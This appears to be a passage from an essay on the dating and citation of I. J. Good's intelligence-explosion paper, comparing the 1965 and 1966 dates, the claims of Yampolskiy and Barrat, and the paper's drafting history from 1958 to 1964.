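Much of the use of 1966 probably comes from reference software, which fills in the publisher's year when a researcher imports a record using the paper's identifier. Researchers who work from older bibliographies tend to get 1965. The reference file for the fourth edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, for instance, lists Good under 1965. A literature review that draws on both kinds of source can end up citing "Good 1965" and "Good 1966" as if they were two papers.

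### Good, Minsky and von Neumann

Roman Yampolskiy dates Good's paper to 1966 in the book chapter where he quotes the passage. He says that Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the mathematician John von Neumann all published on the creation of superintelligent machines that year, which he finds interesting.

Von Neumann died in February 1957. Arthur Burks completed the 1966 book from von Neumann's unfinished work, and Yampolskiy quotes a sentence from it about automata that produce other automata "more complex and of higher potentialities than" themselves. Von Neumann must have had that idea at least about nine years before the book appeared. Good had described his own version of the explosion by December 1958, in the IBM lecture. Of the three, only Minsky might have been writing down new ideas in 1966.

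Yampolskiy says only that they published in the same year, which is true if one accepts the publisher's date for Good, and he doesn't build an argument on it. But readers will naturally picture three people reaching similar conclusions at the same time, perhaps because computers had just become good enough to prompt them. The actual dates span most of a decade, so Good could have heard of von Neumann's ideas before 1958, and Minsky could have read Good's paper before 1966. Neither necessarily happened, but dating all three to one year makes both look impossible.

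Changing 1966 to 1965 would remove Good from the coincidence, but not von Neumann. To see how the ideas developed, a reader needs to know when each man wrote or spoke.

### Barrat's events

Barrat has the right year for the paper and knows that Good gave the first talk in 1962. The problem is with the events he thinks might have been on Good's mind in the "tumultuous 1960s": the hostility of the Soviet Union, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the war in Southeast Asia.

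Barrat presents these events as leading up to Good's creation of the intelligence explosion concept. Those of the 1960s cannot have led to it, because Good had already described the explosion in 1958. They might still have led him to write that human survival depended on the machine, a claim he made in neither the lecture nor the 1962 essay. An event could have done so only if it came before the draft in which that sentence first appeared.

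Of Barrat's events, the Cuban missile crisis is the best one for a writer to keep, because its timing fits best. It took place in October 1962, the month of the Los Angeles talk and six months before Good completed the first draft. He had presumably written the 1962 essay before the crisis, since the anthology containing it came out in London that year. Only the timing supports the connection, though, and Good doesn't mention Cuba in the paper.

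Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, seven months after the first draft, so his death can't have prompted Good to write the paper. It could have affected the opening sentence only if Good added or rewrote that sentence for the May 1964 version, and nothing suggests that he did so because of Kennedy. It is also not obvious why the assassination would have persuaded Good that the whole species was in danger, unless he feared that it would lead to a war.

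Whether Barrat is right about the war in Southeast Asia depends partly on which stage of it he means. American military advisers were already in South Vietnam while Good was drafting, but the first American combat troops didn't land there until March 1965, ten months after he finished the amended version. A reader who knows only the publication date could easily think he wrote it when the war was front-page news every day.

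The Soviet threat existed throughout, so it fits every draft as well as the lecture. Barrat offers his examples only as possibilities, and the Cold War in general is a reasonable guess. But two of his four examples get much of their plausibility from the year 1965, and Good had already finished the text by then.

### The date of the idea

History of Information's entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* is dated 1965 and credits the paper with originating the idea. The paper is from 1965, but Good had already made the argument in the IBM lecture, which IBM issued as a research report on June 2, 1959, according to his publication list.

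Good treated the company's research report as a publication, listing it among his papers and citing it in the passage, though one could object that few people outside the field would have seen it. Anyone who prefers to start with a book could use the weaker argument in Good's 1962 essay, but the paper's reference list dates the anthology containing it to 1963, the year of the New York edition. A reader who relied on that list would date the essay a year too late.

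It is also risky to say that the idea "originated" in 1959. Von Neumann's remark about automata producing better automata is at least two years older, and it resembles the repeated improvement that Good left unstated in the passage. Von Neumann was writing about complexity, while Good applied the argument to machines more intelligent than people. A historian would have to explain that difference before crediting either man.

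The date 1965 fits the phrase "intelligence explosion" better. The phrase probably first appeared in print in the 1965 paper, unless Good used it in the twelve-page paper of January 1963. He writes only "explosion" in the 1959 report and only "explosive" in the essay.

MIRI avoids most of these problems by saying that Good "expressed" the idea in 1965, which is true whoever had it first. A writer who wants to say more could write that Good had published an argument for an intelligence explosion by 1959 and gave it its best-known wording in a paper published in 1965.

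### How to cite the paper

The year in a citation should be the year of publication, because readers use it to find the volume. Drafting dates belong in a note or in the sentence that introduces the quotation, and only where they help, such as when a writer discusses what influenced Good or quotes his references to current events. For example, he calls the IEEE meetings of January 1963 "recent", which would puzzle anyone who thought he was writing in 1965.

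A page number matters more than usual here, because a writer who gives one for each quotation makes it much harder to run separate parts of the paper together. A full citation, with the drafting dates for historical work, would be:

I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" was published in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, vol. 6, edited by F. L. Alt and M. Rubinoff (New York: Academic Press, pp. 31–88). The first draft dates from April 1963 and the amended version from May 1964.
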